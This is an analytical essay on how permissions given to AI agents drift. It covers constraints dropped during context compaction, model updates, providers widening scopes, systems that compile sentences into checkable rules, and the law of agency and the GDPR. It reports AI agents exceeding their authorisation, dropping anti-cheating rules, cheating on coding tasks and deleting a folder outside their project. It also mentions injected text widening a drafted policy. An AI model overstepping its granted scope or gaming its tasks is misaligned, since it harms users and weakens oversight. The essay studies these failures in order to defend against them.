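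Wang and colleagues then inserted other restrictions into long conversations and found that only 17% survived compaction on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found a survival rate of 81% for 269 constraints in 44 real programming sessions. Wang and colleagues probably found a lower rate because they mostly tested smaller models, on conversations largely stitched together from unrelated pieces.

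In the real sessions, compaction dropped 6.2% of the statements about what to build, but 36.8% of those about what the agent shouldn't do or touch. These errors mostly widen the agent's permission, because the summary keeps the task and drops the limits on it. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the limits. Their summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many of them.

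The loss also builds up, because each summary draws on the one before. In long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. Salle and colleagues didn't find that the missing rules led to cheating. In the runs where cheating occurred, it had begun before the first compaction. In the real sessions, the researchers checked only the summaries, not what the agents did next.

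Long-term memory has the same weakness. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), memory systems that merged stored notes kept a claim but dropped the limits on its use in 48 of 49 tested combinations of system and model. An assistant might remember that the user's card is on file but forget that it was only for train tickets. Labelling each memory with what it authorised eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of restrictions by copying them out of the conversation before compaction and attaching them to the summary.

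A restriction can also remain in a long conversation but gradually affect the model less. *Governance Decay* distinguishes this fading from deletion by compaction.

### A new model reads the old text

Standing rules and policy files can easily outlast the model that first read them. There seems to be no documented case of a model update widening an existing permission, but the differences between models make one likely. Zhang and colleagues gave every model they tested the same tasks. On OpenAI's agent software, with the models set to reason at length, GPT-5.6 Sol acted outside its authorisation in 10.5% of runs and GLM 5.3 in 26.6%. A user who switched from Sol to GLM would have seen overreach in about two and a half times as many runs, with the permission worded exactly as before.

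Those models come from different companies, so the gap may be larger than between two versions of the same model. An update can also make a model more careful. GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 of the three anti-cheating rules at each compaction, and the later GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76. Nobody has published an experiment that gives the same old permissions to successive versions of a model and counts the actions each version allows.

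Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when permission should survive a change in the agent. They point out that existing policies restrict what an agent may do with its tools, but don't settle whether permission given to the old agent still holds for the new one. They propose setting a ceiling on the agent's authority when the user gives permission. Below that ceiling, the agent's authority could shrink freely but grow only on specified evidence, and nothing the agent produced could raise the ceiling. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for trading agents. When someone replaces the model, evidence about the old model no longer counts and the agent's authority shrinks.

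A ceiling works well for a spending limit, but it is much harder to set for "anything personal", because the words that define the ceiling are the ones the new model might interpret differently.

### A provider changes what a label covers

Machine-checkable scopes can also widen, because the provider can add operations to a scope later. The scope's string and the user's answer stay the same, but the scope then authorises more operations than the user understands it to.

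Android sorts its permissions into groups, such as one for text messages and one for contacts. The Hacker News (2014) reported that Google told people who used automatic updates that they wouldn't need to review a new permission if they had already accepted its group for that app. Android later began to ask for permissions while an app was running, but kept this rule. For example, a user may let a login app read text messages to find a security code. If a later version also requests permission to send them, Android grants it without asking the user.

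*Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) confirmed on phones running Android 16 that no new prompt appears when an app adds a permission in a group where the user has already granted one. It also compared successive versions of 2.24 million apps published between 2013 and 2025, and found that 17% had added a permission in a group they already used. That figure is based on what apps requested, so it doesn't measure how many people had granted the first permission and then received the update. *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) found that apps used over 56% of the permissions they gained in this way.

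In these cases the app's developer starts the change by requesting more, but the provider can also cause a change without the developer. Moltmann's *DO NOT MERGE (O) Revoke permision when group changed*, a note on a correction to Android's code, describes what happened if an update moved a permission from one group to another. If the user had granted that permission, the phone would then treat the new group as approved, even though the user might never have accepted anything in it. The correction revokes the permission when its group changes.

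A recent case concerns Google's API keys, strings that identify a developer's project when a website uses a service such as Google Maps. Google had told developers that these keys weren't secret and could appear in a page's source code. Then it launched the Gemini API, which gives programs access to Google's AI models. Leon explains in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that once anyone on a project enabled the Gemini API, the project's existing keys could gain access to it without warning. A stranger who copied a key from a map page could then read files that the project had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges. Leon's company, Truffle Security, found 2,863 such keys on public websites. One belonged to Google and had been public since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

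New keys were "unrestricted" by default, so they worked for every service the project had enabled. The rule stayed the same while the list of enabled services grew, as in Cedar's example of the interns and the to-do list. Somebody decided to enable Gemini, but they weren't deciding what a map key from three years earlier could do. Google at first replied that the behaviour was intended, but reclassified it as a bug in December 2025. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* reports that Gemini now rejects unrestricted keys, and that Google planned for it to reject all keys of the old type by September 2026.

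### What a grantor could notice

Hardly any of these changes produces a signal when it happens. In most cases, a grantor could notice only that a prompt they might have expected did not appear.

| Route | What the grantor can see | What a record would need | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval treated as a precedent | An action without a prompt | Earlier refusals, and what each approval covered | A few of Anthropic's missed cases; five advisories |
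| Request waives a setting | The finished draft | The setting, the request and the tag on the call | One product, repeated at least three times |
| Paraphrase between agents | Usually only the result | Every handoff message | A benchmark of 600 tasks |
| Instruction lost in compaction | Their own message, unchanged | The summary that replaced the conversation | Two sets of experiments; Yue's inbox |
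| Model update | Perhaps a new model name | The model version, and the same requests put to both versions | Differences between models only |
| Provider redefines a scope | The same label or key | Dated lists of what the scope authorises | Millions of Android apps; 2,863 keys |

A copy of the permission's text does not help by itself, because the text is the same at both dates. Recording the model version too would help separate a model update from the other causes. *Anumati* (2026) proposes a consent record with a fingerprint of the agent's model, tools and main settings, and the parties would reconsider the consent whenever the fingerprint changed. This would detect an announced model update, but not one that a provider made without changing the model's name. It would also miss a lost instruction or a precedent, because neither changes the model or its settings.

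Past rulings are the most useful part of a record and probably the hardest to collect. A log of tool calls shows what the agent did, but the test also needs cases where it held back, and an agent that decides not to delete a receipt usually makes no call to log. A company could fill this gap by giving the agent the same sample requests at regular intervals and after every update. A reviewing model's refusals are easier to keep because each one is a separate decision.

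Another option is to notify the user, though notices take attention. Akanji and colleagues built an app that compares each Android update with the previous version and alerts the user when the update adds a permission to a group they have already approved. On one phone over 96 days, it found 23 such additions in 13 apps, or about one alert every four days. That rate is tolerable on a phone, but an agent that reported every compaction and handoff would bring back the many prompts that standing rules are meant to reduce.

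### Following one permission over time

No published study seems to have followed both a natural-language permission and the person who wrote it for months. Akanji and colleagues come closest, but they followed machine-checkable permissions. Wang and colleagues compared the same instruction before and after compaction within a single session, and Xu and colleagues compared ways of organising agents, not results from different dates. The evidence that a sentence is interpreted more broadly over weeks or months therefore consists of incidents and reasonable inference.

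Such a study would have to track the user who gave the permission as well as the assistant, because people change their minds about what counts as personal, often without telling anyone. Every month, researchers could show a user the same fifty messages and ask which ones the assistant may delete without checking, then give the assistant those messages with the original wording of the permission. If the assistant deleted more over time while the user's answers stayed the same, the assistant would have widened the permission on its own. If both changed together, the assistant would have followed an unwritten change in what the user wanted.

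## Turning sentences into checkable rules

A permission is less likely to drift if a model interprets it only once. In this hybrid approach, a person writes a sentence, a model drafts a formal rule from it, and a program applies the rule to every later action. Switching models or condensing the conversation then can't change what the rule allows.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* set out this programme in January 2025, with the user reviewing each drafted rule, as in the financial folders example. The paper left the accuracy of the translation to later work, but it described the main difficulties. Users may miss subtle errors, especially in long policies. An attacker's text may lead the model to draft a wider policy than the user wanted. The policy can also go out of date when someone adds files or accounts that the user didn't foresee.

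### Compiling the Lisbon request

Compiling a sentence means translating it into a form that a program can apply. The Lisbon request contains two permissions, so a compiler would first separate them. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) uses a model for this step. For example, the model splits a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them into two statements about nurses. It then fills in six fields for each statement: the decision (allow or deny), who may act, the action, the resource, any conditions, and the purpose.

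Applied to the Lisbon request, the fields would look something like this:

| Words | Field | What the compiler can do |
|---|---|---|
| "my … email" | Resource | Fill in the account, or ask if the user has two |
| "Tidy up" | Action | Ask whether to archive, trash or erase |
| "old" | Condition | Ask for an age |
| "book me" | Action | Fill in a payment for one guest |
| "something" | Resource | Ask whether the user wants a room, a flight or both |
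| "the Lisbon conference" | Condition | Fill in the city, and look up the dates in the invitation |
| "for" | Purpose | Record it, though a program can check only the city and dates |
| "reasonable" | Condition | Ask for a maximum price, which covers part of the meaning |

Suppose the user has one account and answers the four remaining questions. The assistant may move advertising and expired notifications to the trash if they are more than two years old. The user wants a room, not a flight, for up to €120 a night. The compiler can now write two rules, shown here in simplified form:

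```
allow move_to_trash(message)
  if message.label is "advertising" or "expired notification"
  and message.age_in_months > 24

allow pay_for_room(booking), at most once
  if booking.city is "Lisbon"
  and booking.dates match the invitation
  and booking.price_per_night <= 120 EUR
```

Most of these limits came from the user's answers rather than the original sentence. The user had to supply a number and a list of categories to define "old", which made the word itself unnecessary.

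"Reasonable" is hard to turn into a checkable rule because it depends on more than price. The second rule would allow a €40 bunk in a dormitory an hour from the venue but refuse a €130 room, even if nothing nearby cost less that week. A compiler can at best turn "reasonable" into outer limits and leave the assistant to judge what is reasonable within them.

### A task that authorises only its own steps

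PAuth, the system that Sharma and colleagues propose, treats the task itself as the permission. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved works out which calls it should expect. In the main example, a user wants to pay off a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account, but only if the balance is over $1,000. Chase handles the request as follows:

1. Chase's own model translates the task into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
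2. Ordinary software removes everything that doesn't affect the call to Chase. What remains is a *slice*, which says that Chase should expect a transfer to Citi of a quarter of the balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed *envelope*, which also records the request that produced the figure.
4. The agent requests a transfer. Chase checks Citi's signature, calculates $1,200 / 4 = $300, and compares the amount and the recipient with those in the request.

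If the agent requests $301, or $300 for someone else, Chase asks the user. The agent can't get a larger payment through by inventing a balance, because it can't forge Citi's signature.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing an amount, using a different tool or skipping a condition. When the tasks stated every detail, PAuth authorised all 100 and stopped all 634 calls. With the tasks as originally worded, it still stopped all 634 but authorised only 71 tasks without asking the user.

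The other 29 tasks left out details or referred to information stored elsewhere, so the researchers had rewritten them. For example, they changed an instruction to add a colleague to "the necessary channels" in a chat program so that it named the two channels. Most of the work of turning the Lisbon request into a checkable rule is this kind of rewriting. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem, and suggest that the agent could read its interpretation back to the user, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary.

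PAuth can compile some kinds of choice. In one test task, the user asks for the cheapest item under $80, which a program can find by comparing prices. "The cheapest room under €120" should work the same way. But if a step requires a model's judgment, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the service has to ask the user. "Something reasonable" would presumably lead to an ordinary approval prompt for one particular hotel.

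Slices aren't easy to review, even for the people who designed them. In another example, a user has moved house and wants the bank to change a standing rent payment to the new landlord's account. The published slice looks for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new account, so it would find nothing if the rent still went to the old landlord, as it normally would. Two of the researchers checked the slices for all 100 tasks and judged them faithful. The task passed, so the test data may have hidden the problem. In practice, this error would probably cause a needless prompt rather than a wrong payment.

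### Rules that pass their own tests

Prose2Policy writes rules in Rego, the language of the widely used policy checker Open Policy Agent, along with tests for each rule. A positive test is a request the rule should allow, and a negative test is one it should refuse. From 485 statements about access, the tool accepted 389 as clear enough and produced 371 rules that compiled. Of these, 82.2% passed their positive tests and 98.9% passed their negative ones. Negative tests are easier to pass, since a rule that refuses everything passes all of them.

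These figures depend a lot on how the tool writes the tests. When a fixed procedure wrote them instead of a model, the share of rules passing the positive tests fell to 62.1%, though the rules were apparently the same. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures on the positive tests to the tests themselves. They may be right, but then passing those tests is also weak evidence that a rule is correct.

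Their later paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (September 2026), compares a more elaborate version of the pipeline with a single prompt that asks the same model for a Rego rule. The pipeline produced a rule that passed every check for 50.3% of 372 statements, and the single prompt did so for 15.3%. Most of the difference comes from the 295 statements for which the single prompt produced no rule, 117 of which the pipeline handled successfully. On the other 77, the pipeline succeeded for 70 and the single prompt for 57.

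Errors that remain after a rule compiles are more worrying, because many of them widen the permission. A model may drop a phrase such as "for their team", or turn "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. The pipeline checks for some of these errors. For instance, if the sentence mentions people's "own records" and the rule doesn't compare the owner with the person asking, the software sends the rule back to the model. With this check, all five rules of this kind included the comparison, compared with only two of five from the single prompt. These numbers are small, and each check works only for a type of phrase that someone anticipated.

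The tests can't catch a misreading because they come from the same six fields as the rule. If the model interprets "old" as more than 12 months, it may test the rule on a message from 13 months ago, and the rule will pass. If the rule contains a condition that a positive test request doesn't meet, the pipeline adds the missing details to the request, so a rule with an unwanted extra condition could pass too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that by "correct" they mean passing the checks, not matching what the writer intended. They plan to separate rule writing from test writing.

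### Translating the rule back into prose

A rule can also be translated back into English so that a reader can compare it with the original sentence. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) describes a system that does this. A model first fills in a template stating who may, must or must not do what, to which resource and under which condition. A compiler that uses no model turns the template into a policy, and fixed software writes each rule as an English sentence. In a separate call, a model then checks whether the original sentence states that rule. If the check fails, a person reviews the rule.

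The researchers tried this on 714 sentences from documents about health records, university courses and academic conferences. They judged 95.7% of the translations faithful to the sentence and found errors in the other 31. The automatic check flagged 75 sentences for a person to review, including 26 of the 31 with errors. Of the other 49 flagged sentences, 24 had minor problems and 25 were correct. A person would read about a tenth of the sentences instead of all of them, which would reduce the work for an organisation with hundreds of rules but not for someone making a single request to an assistant.

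Back-translation is poor at exposing omissions. In four of the 31 errors the rule had lost a condition, and the check missed three of those, probably because the judge checks whether the sentence states the rule. Suppose the sentence lets students register until a deadline, but the rule lets them register at any time. The back-translation is "students may register", which is close to what the sentence says. A judge would be more likely to notice the missing deadline if it also had to account for every phrase of the original.

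The check catches other errors much more reliably. When the researchers deliberately gave 120 rules the wrong resource, it found 98.3% of them. Simple tests that use no model also helped catch errors. One flags any sentence containing a word such as "may" or "must" if the template records no permission or duty.

A correct translation can still fail when it reaches the program that enforces it. Habib and colleagues used the Policy Machine, software from the US standards agency NIST, which can't check conditions. If they left the conditions out, 98 of 715 permissions would give more access than the text allowed, so they recommend withholding those permissions and having another program check the conditions. Their template also can't express quantities, so it couldn't record a limit of €120 a night.

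### When a model writes the limits on a model

All these systems face the objection that they are circular. A formal rule is meant to avoid relying on a model's reading of a sentence when the agent acts, but the rule comes from a model's reading of the same sentence. If the assistant and the model that drafts the rule both interpret "old" as more than a year old, the program will approve the deletions it was supposed to prevent.

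Surapani and colleagues raise two parts of this objection. Discussing PAuth, they warn that a manipulated prompt could request a wider slice than the user intended. They also point out that a check may rely on facts "produced by the very model it governs". The rule for the Lisbon mailbox has this weakness if the assistant itself assigns the label "advertising". The mail provider's own labels would be safer, even if they were less accurate.

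The objection is much stronger for honest misreadings than for attacks. A system can draft the rule before the agent opens any emails or web pages, so instructions hidden in a hotel listing arrive too late to change it. The models that write PAuth's slices have no access to outside data. Attackers can still tamper with details that the agent looks up beforehand, such as the conference dates, since anyone can send the user a false invitation. In PAuth, the agent therefore writes these details into the task and highlights them, so that the user sees them before signing.

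Sharma and colleagues also argue that a badly translated task will rarely let a wrong action through, because the faulty rule would have to match the agent's faulty request by coincidence, out of many possible amounts and account numbers. This argument is convincing when the errors are unrelated, but not when both models misread the same word in the same way. The researchers assumed that tasks were unambiguous, so their tests weren't designed to show how often this happens.

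Using a different model for the check seems to help only a little. In Habib and colleagues' first check, the judge was the same model that had filled in the templates, and it found 26 of the 31 errors. A judge from another company's family of models found 24, and the two together found 27. Independent models are useful for catching slips, but they can't recover information that the sentence doesn't contain.

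A template can expose gaps in a written permission, as a required amount field does in a structured payment request. For example, Prose2Policy stops if it can't identify who may act, on what, or how, and reports what is missing. But a template doesn't improve the model's reading. In Habib and colleagues' experiment, forcing the model to follow the template raised the share of usable outputs from 95.5% to 100% but hardly changed how often the outputs matched the rules that human annotators had written.

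Nearly every version of the idea ultimately depends on the user. One of PAuth's security assumptions is that the user carefully reviews every task before submitting it, but evidence from approval prompts suggests that many people won't review tasks that carefully.

### Whether confirmation moves the problem

Asking users to confirm a back-translation moves part of the comprehension problem to that step, because they understood their own sentence but now have to judge one they didn't write. Omissions are also hard to spot, just as phone users struggled to tell what a list of permissions left out. None of these studies tested whether ordinary users notice when a back-translated rule is wrong.

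Still, the new problem is easier in some ways. The user reads the rule once, before the agent acts, and can compare it with a sentence they have just written. Back-translation also replaces vague words with specific ones. Someone who wrote "old" may not realise that the assistant took it to mean more than 12 months, but they could easily notice this in "The assistant may move any message more than 12 months old to the trash."

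If the model that drafted the rule also writes the sentence summarising it, that sentence may describe the rule as intended rather than as written, and so hide a missing condition. A summary generated from a fixed template, like the one Habib and colleagues use, can only include what the rule contains.

Examples might work better than prose. The system could apply the rule to the mailbox without moving anything and report that it covers 3,500 messages. A user who expected about 2,000 would have reason to check the rule. The system could also draft two versions of the rule, one for each plausible meaning of "old", and find a message they treat differently. Cedar's comparison tool already finds such differences between access rules. The user would then only have to decide whether the assistant may trash, say, an 18-month-old newsletter. The system would need to choose the example carefully,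 since an easy case would reassure the user without testing the doubtful part of the rule.

### Limits that users choose and refine

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a system for agents that use the Model Context Protocol. When an agent tries to take a specific action, the user decides how far the approval should extend. For example, if the agent tries to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow the search in one file or in the whole folder. Later searches within that limit need no approval. If the agent tries to search the user's entire home folder, ConLeash prompts the user again, and the user can widen the limit or refuse.

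ConLeash describes each action by four properties: where the data comes from (*l*ᵢ), where it goes (*l*ₒ), whether it is sensitive (*τ*), and what the action does, such as reading or deleting (*e*). A new action falls within an approved limit, marked here with a prime, when all four properties do:

*l*ᵢ ⊑ *l*ᵢ′ and *l*ₒ ⊑ *l*ₒ′ and *τ* ⊑ *τ*′ and *e* ⊑ *e*′

The symbol ⊑ means "is no broader than". A single file is no broader than its folder, and reading alone is no broader than reading and writing. The sensitivity label stays with the data, so an agent can't avoid a limit by compressing a private file and emailing the archive. A model describes the action in these terms, and a program then makes the comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only as far as the model's description is correct.

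ConLeash also lets users type prohibitions. One call to a model drafts a formal rule, and a separate call writes test cases with expected answers. If the rule fails a test, the model redrafts it. Once ConLeash accepts a prohibition, no later approval overrides it.

Sixteen people who used AI agents tried ConLeash. With ordinary prompts, they chose "Always Allow" in 13.3% of their decisions, which allowed everything the tool could do. With ConLeash, they chose it in 46.3%, but each choice applied only within a limit. Fifteen preferred ConLeash, and one had no preference. The study doesn't show whether the limits people chose were the ones they wanted, and a person tired of prompts might pick the widest option.

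Each participant also wrote three prohibitions, and ConLeash correctly compiled and enforced 45 of the 48. The other three were too vague, such as "don't touch my photos". It's unclear whether "touch" includes opening a photo, or which images count as the user's. A system that can't compile a sentence can ask about it, which is better than guessing. The successes came from tasks about files, folders and recipients, which are relatively easy to list. ConLeash can't yet express time limits such as "allow for today", or distinguish a company's own staff from outsiders when an agent invites people to a meeting.

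Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions that contained 291 steps beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash detected 278 of them and Claude Code's auto mode only 6. They defined those steps by the kind of limit ConLeash uses, so the comparison favours it. Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in itself, as they acknowledge, so a user might want both kinds of check. In one session, an agent with permission to work in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary change to local files.

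### A sentence beside a formal version

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Payments need a record that merchants and banks can check, and an earlier version of AP2 included one called an *intent mandate*, which kept the user's description of what they wanted to buy next to formal limits. In the published example, the description reads "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". Other fields require the shoes to be refundable and give an expiry time, while the fields for merchants and product codes are empty.

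A program could check the expiry time and whether the shoes are refundable, but not whether they are cool. The example's structured fields also don't specify red or a size, so a pair of blue shoes in the wrong size would satisfy those fields and still violate the sentence. The price could be missing too. Sample code that ArthurChiao reproduced on a blog has the shopping agent leave the user's price guidance out of the mandate, which the merchant would see, and use it only to filter products.

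The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, no longer has intent mandates. A *checkout mandate* now covers what the agent may buy, and a *payment mandate* covers how it may pay. Either can be *open*, meaning it sets limits on a future purchase, or *closed*, meaning it refers to a specific one. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the budget goes in the open payment mandate, which the agent shares with the companies that process the payment.

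When a purchase will happen in the user's absence, the agent drafts the open mandates and repeats back what it thinks it should buy. The user then approves the mandates on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not use a language model. The merchant and the payment companies check the purchase against the limits with ordinary code. This partly answers the circularity objection, because the agent can't alter the mandates after the user has signed them. But the agent still writes them, and the specification doesn't cover how it works out what the user wants. The protocol therefore protects the translation from changes without checking its accuracy.

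One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 is easy to turn into a limit, but "close to the main stage" needs a new type of limit, and whoever adds one must also supply the procedure for evaluating it. Someone could do that for distance from a stage, but could hardly do it for a word like "reasonable". A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the user's needs may require the user to return to confirm the purchase.

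Suppose a user asks for a room at no more than €120 a night, the agent mistakenly enters the limit as €210, and the user approves the mandate without noticing. Under the current version of AP2, the formal limit prevails at payment, because that is what the merchant and the payment companies check. This makes the outcome predictable for them, but the user pays for the agent's mistake. If the user's sentence prevailed instead, the merchant would have to interpret a conversation it wasn't part of.

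A system could also let a purchase through only when both versions allow it. If *F* is the set of purchases that the formal limits allow, and *S* is the set that a reviewing model takes the sentence to allow, the enforced scope would be

*E* = *F* ∩ *S*

This would stop both the €210 room and the blue shoes, provided the reviewing model read the sentence correctly. If the model read it too narrowly, it would stop some purchases the user wanted, but it could never allow one that the formal limits forbid. For a hotel booking, that protection is usually worth a short delay while the system asks the user.

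If there is a dispute after the payment, a court need not rely on the same version of the permission as the software did. AP2 treats the mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and each company saw. That evidence would show that the user approved €210. To show that the agent mistranslated the request, the user would also need a record of the original sentence.

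## Whose reading counts in law

Even if the original sentence were on record, someone would have to decide what it permitted. Suppose the assistant books the Lisbon room at €240 a night with no right to cancel, and the user, who had meant €120 at most, refuses to pay. An outsider might think that "something reasonable" allowed up to €200 in a conference week, while the assistant took it to allow €240. The provider's system recorded only a request to book and a payment setting of "always allow", with no price limit.

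Each of these four readings can matter in law. Which one counts most depends on who is in dispute and whether the dispute is about a contract or personal data.

### If a human assistant had made the booking

Agency law covers people who act on behalf of others. It calls them "agents", but here they are called human assistants, and the person they act for is called the user. The rules below come from the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), in which the American Law Institute summarises US case law. The Restatement isn't binding, but American courts often follow it. Other countries' rules could also apply in a case involving a hotel in Portugal.

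An assistant has *actual authority* to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the user has communicated to them, that the user wants it done. This differs from both the intended scope and the construed scope. Let *C* be the assistant's construed scope, and *R* the actions that a reasonable person in the assistant's position would take the permission to allow. Actual authority then covers roughly

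*C* ∩ *R*

If *R* stops at €200 a night, the assistant had no actual authority to pay €240, even if they sincerely thought the price was fine. They had authority to pay €180, even though the user privately meant a limit of €120. But if the assistant knew about the €120 limit, perhaps from an earlier trip, that meaning counts and *R* stops at €120.

*Implied authority* is the part of actual authority that the user didn't spell out. It includes whatever is necessary or incidental to the task, as the assistant reasonably understands it. An assistant asked to book a hotel can give the user's name, pay with the saved card and accept ordinary check-in rules. It probably can't join a paid loyalty scheme, and it's doubtful that it could mention the user's bad knee unless the user needed a particular room.

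Under *apparent authority*, the user is bound if the hotel reasonably believed the assistant had authority and that belief can be traced to something the user said or did. The assistant's own assurance isn't enough. But a user who saves a card on a booking site and gives an assistant the login has done something the hotel can rely on. The hotel never saw the words "something reasonable", so it could hold the user to the €240 booking even though the assistant had no actual authority to make it. The user could then seek compensation from the assistant.

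The user can also approve the booking afterwards, which the law calls *ratification*. A user who learns the price and decides to keep the room can't later say that the assistant had no permission. In Yan's experiment, people approved purchases that nobody had requested. Under agency law, an informed approval would usually make such a purchase binding, but ratification requires knowing the important facts, and a person who clicked without reading might not have known them.

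### Why the fit with AI agents is disputed

Software can't be an agent in this legal sense because it can't agree to act for someone, owe them loyalty or pay compensation. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction in ways nobody expected. On that view, the user booked the room personally, using a tool, so the tool's authority is irrelevant. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows automated programs to form a contract even if no person reviewed its terms.

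This is simple for the hotel but harsh on the user. If a human assistant had misread the permission, the user would at least have had someone to claim against. With a tool, the user's main protection against the hotel would be the ordinary law of mistake, which might help if the price was €2,400 and obviously an error, but probably not if it was €240.

The comparison with a tool is also weaker than it was in 2006, because a model has to work out what "reasonable" means and a card terminal doesn't. Agency law developed to handle incomplete instructions given to someone who has to use judgment, and the Lisbon request fits that description well. A court could borrow agency law's test by asking what a competent human assistant would have understood from the same messages, without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

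It would still have to decide who pays if the model failed that test. The obvious candidate is the provider, which chose the model, wrote its instructions and designed its approval settings. A provider that offers to arrange travel looks rather like a travel agency, and under the Restatement, what the parties call their relationship doesn't settle whether it is an agency relationship. But the provider may never have agreed to act for this user in this transaction. It may have supplied software that the user directed, as a spreadsheet maker does. The answer could reasonably differ between an always-on service that the provider runs and a program on the user's own computer.

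Technical standards could also change what a hotel is entitled to believe. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes credentials that let an outside service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. A hotel that had received a credential with a €120 limit could hardly claim it believed €240 was authorised, but a credential without a limit would support that claim.

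### Consent to the use of personal data

European data-protection law starts instead with whether an organisation may use someone's personal data at all. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the *controller*, and a company that handles data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*. Reading or deleting a message counts as processing.

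Consent is one of six legal grounds for processing. Article 4(11) defines it as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Article 7 requires the controller to be able to show that the person consented. It also requires a request for consent in a document about other matters to stand out from them and use plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but this doesn't make the earlier processing unlawful.

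Suppose a user connects a mailbox and types "manage my email", and the provider treats those words as consent. They satisfy one of the four requirements fairly well, which is that consent be "unambiguous". This means the act of agreeing must leave no doubt that the person agreed. Typing an instruction is a much clearer sign of agreement than failing to untick a box, even if the instruction itself could mean several things.

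The sentence meets the "specific" requirement less well. Managing email might mean sorting it, answering it or deleting it, and a provider might stretch the word to include building a profile of the user. The sentence also doesn't tell the user who will receive the messages or for what purposes, so the provider has to explain this beforehand. "Manage my email" could therefore complete a valid consent if it followed a clear notice, but it is too general to be valid consent by itself. Whether the consent was freely given depends on the surrounding terms. Under Article 7(4), it counts against the provider if the user must agree to processing that the service doesn't need in order to use the assistant.

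The provider may not need consent for the basic service. Article 6 also permits processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned, and an assistant can't sort messages without reading them. But this ground wouldn't obviously extend to training a new model on the user's messages. It also doesn't cover the people who wrote to the user, since they have no contract with the provider. To process their data, the provider would need another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs theirs.

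Health information has stricter rules. Article 9 prohibits processing it unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and a contract for an ordinary service isn't an exception. If a provider relied on explicit consent to tell the hotel about the user's knee, the instruction "book me something reasonable" would be a very weak basis.

### When the purpose changes

Article 5(1)(b) sets out *purpose limitation*, which requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. If an organisation wants to use the data for something else without asking for consent, Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, among others, when deciding whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

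Suppose the provider has read the mailbox to tidy it, and now wants to use messages about the Lisbon trip to advertise hotels. The factors would apply roughly as follows:

| Factor in Article 6(4) | The hotel advertising |
|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Weak, since tidying doesn't involve selling anything |
| Context of collection | A private mailbox, opened to a service for the user's own benefit |
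| Nature of the data | May reveal health, religion or money problems |
| Consequences for the person | Unwanted advertising, and possibly disclosure of the trip |
| Safeguards | Removing names might help, but would make the advertising less useful |

The provider would probably fail the test. Using the same messages to detect a forged hotel invoice is more likely to pass, because it protects the user and is closer to what they would expect. Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* relates the test to people's legitimate expectations about how an organisation will use their data.

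The rule is stricter if the organisation originally relied on consent. According to guidelines from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on law and ethics in information technology, widening the purposes beyond those a person agreed to is incompatible, unless the new purposes are compatible ones approved in advance. The organisation would normally have to ask for consent again.

Purpose limitation addresses some cases in which a permission widens while its text stays the same, but it works much better against new purposes than against broader readings of an old one. An assistant that asked before deleting receipts in March but deletes them without asking in September is still serving the same purpose, tidying the mailbox. The user might have a stronger argument under Article 5(1)(f) of the GDPR, which requires appropriate security against accidental loss and destruction.

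### Cookie rules under negotiation

The EU is reconsidering when websites need consent for cookies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* describes one part, a new Article 88a of the GDPR that would take over the rules for personal data from users' devices and exempt more cases from consent. Another part would have introduced an automated browser signal to replace banners. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, removed the signal from its draft in June 2026. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* reports that the removal followed intense industry lobbying.

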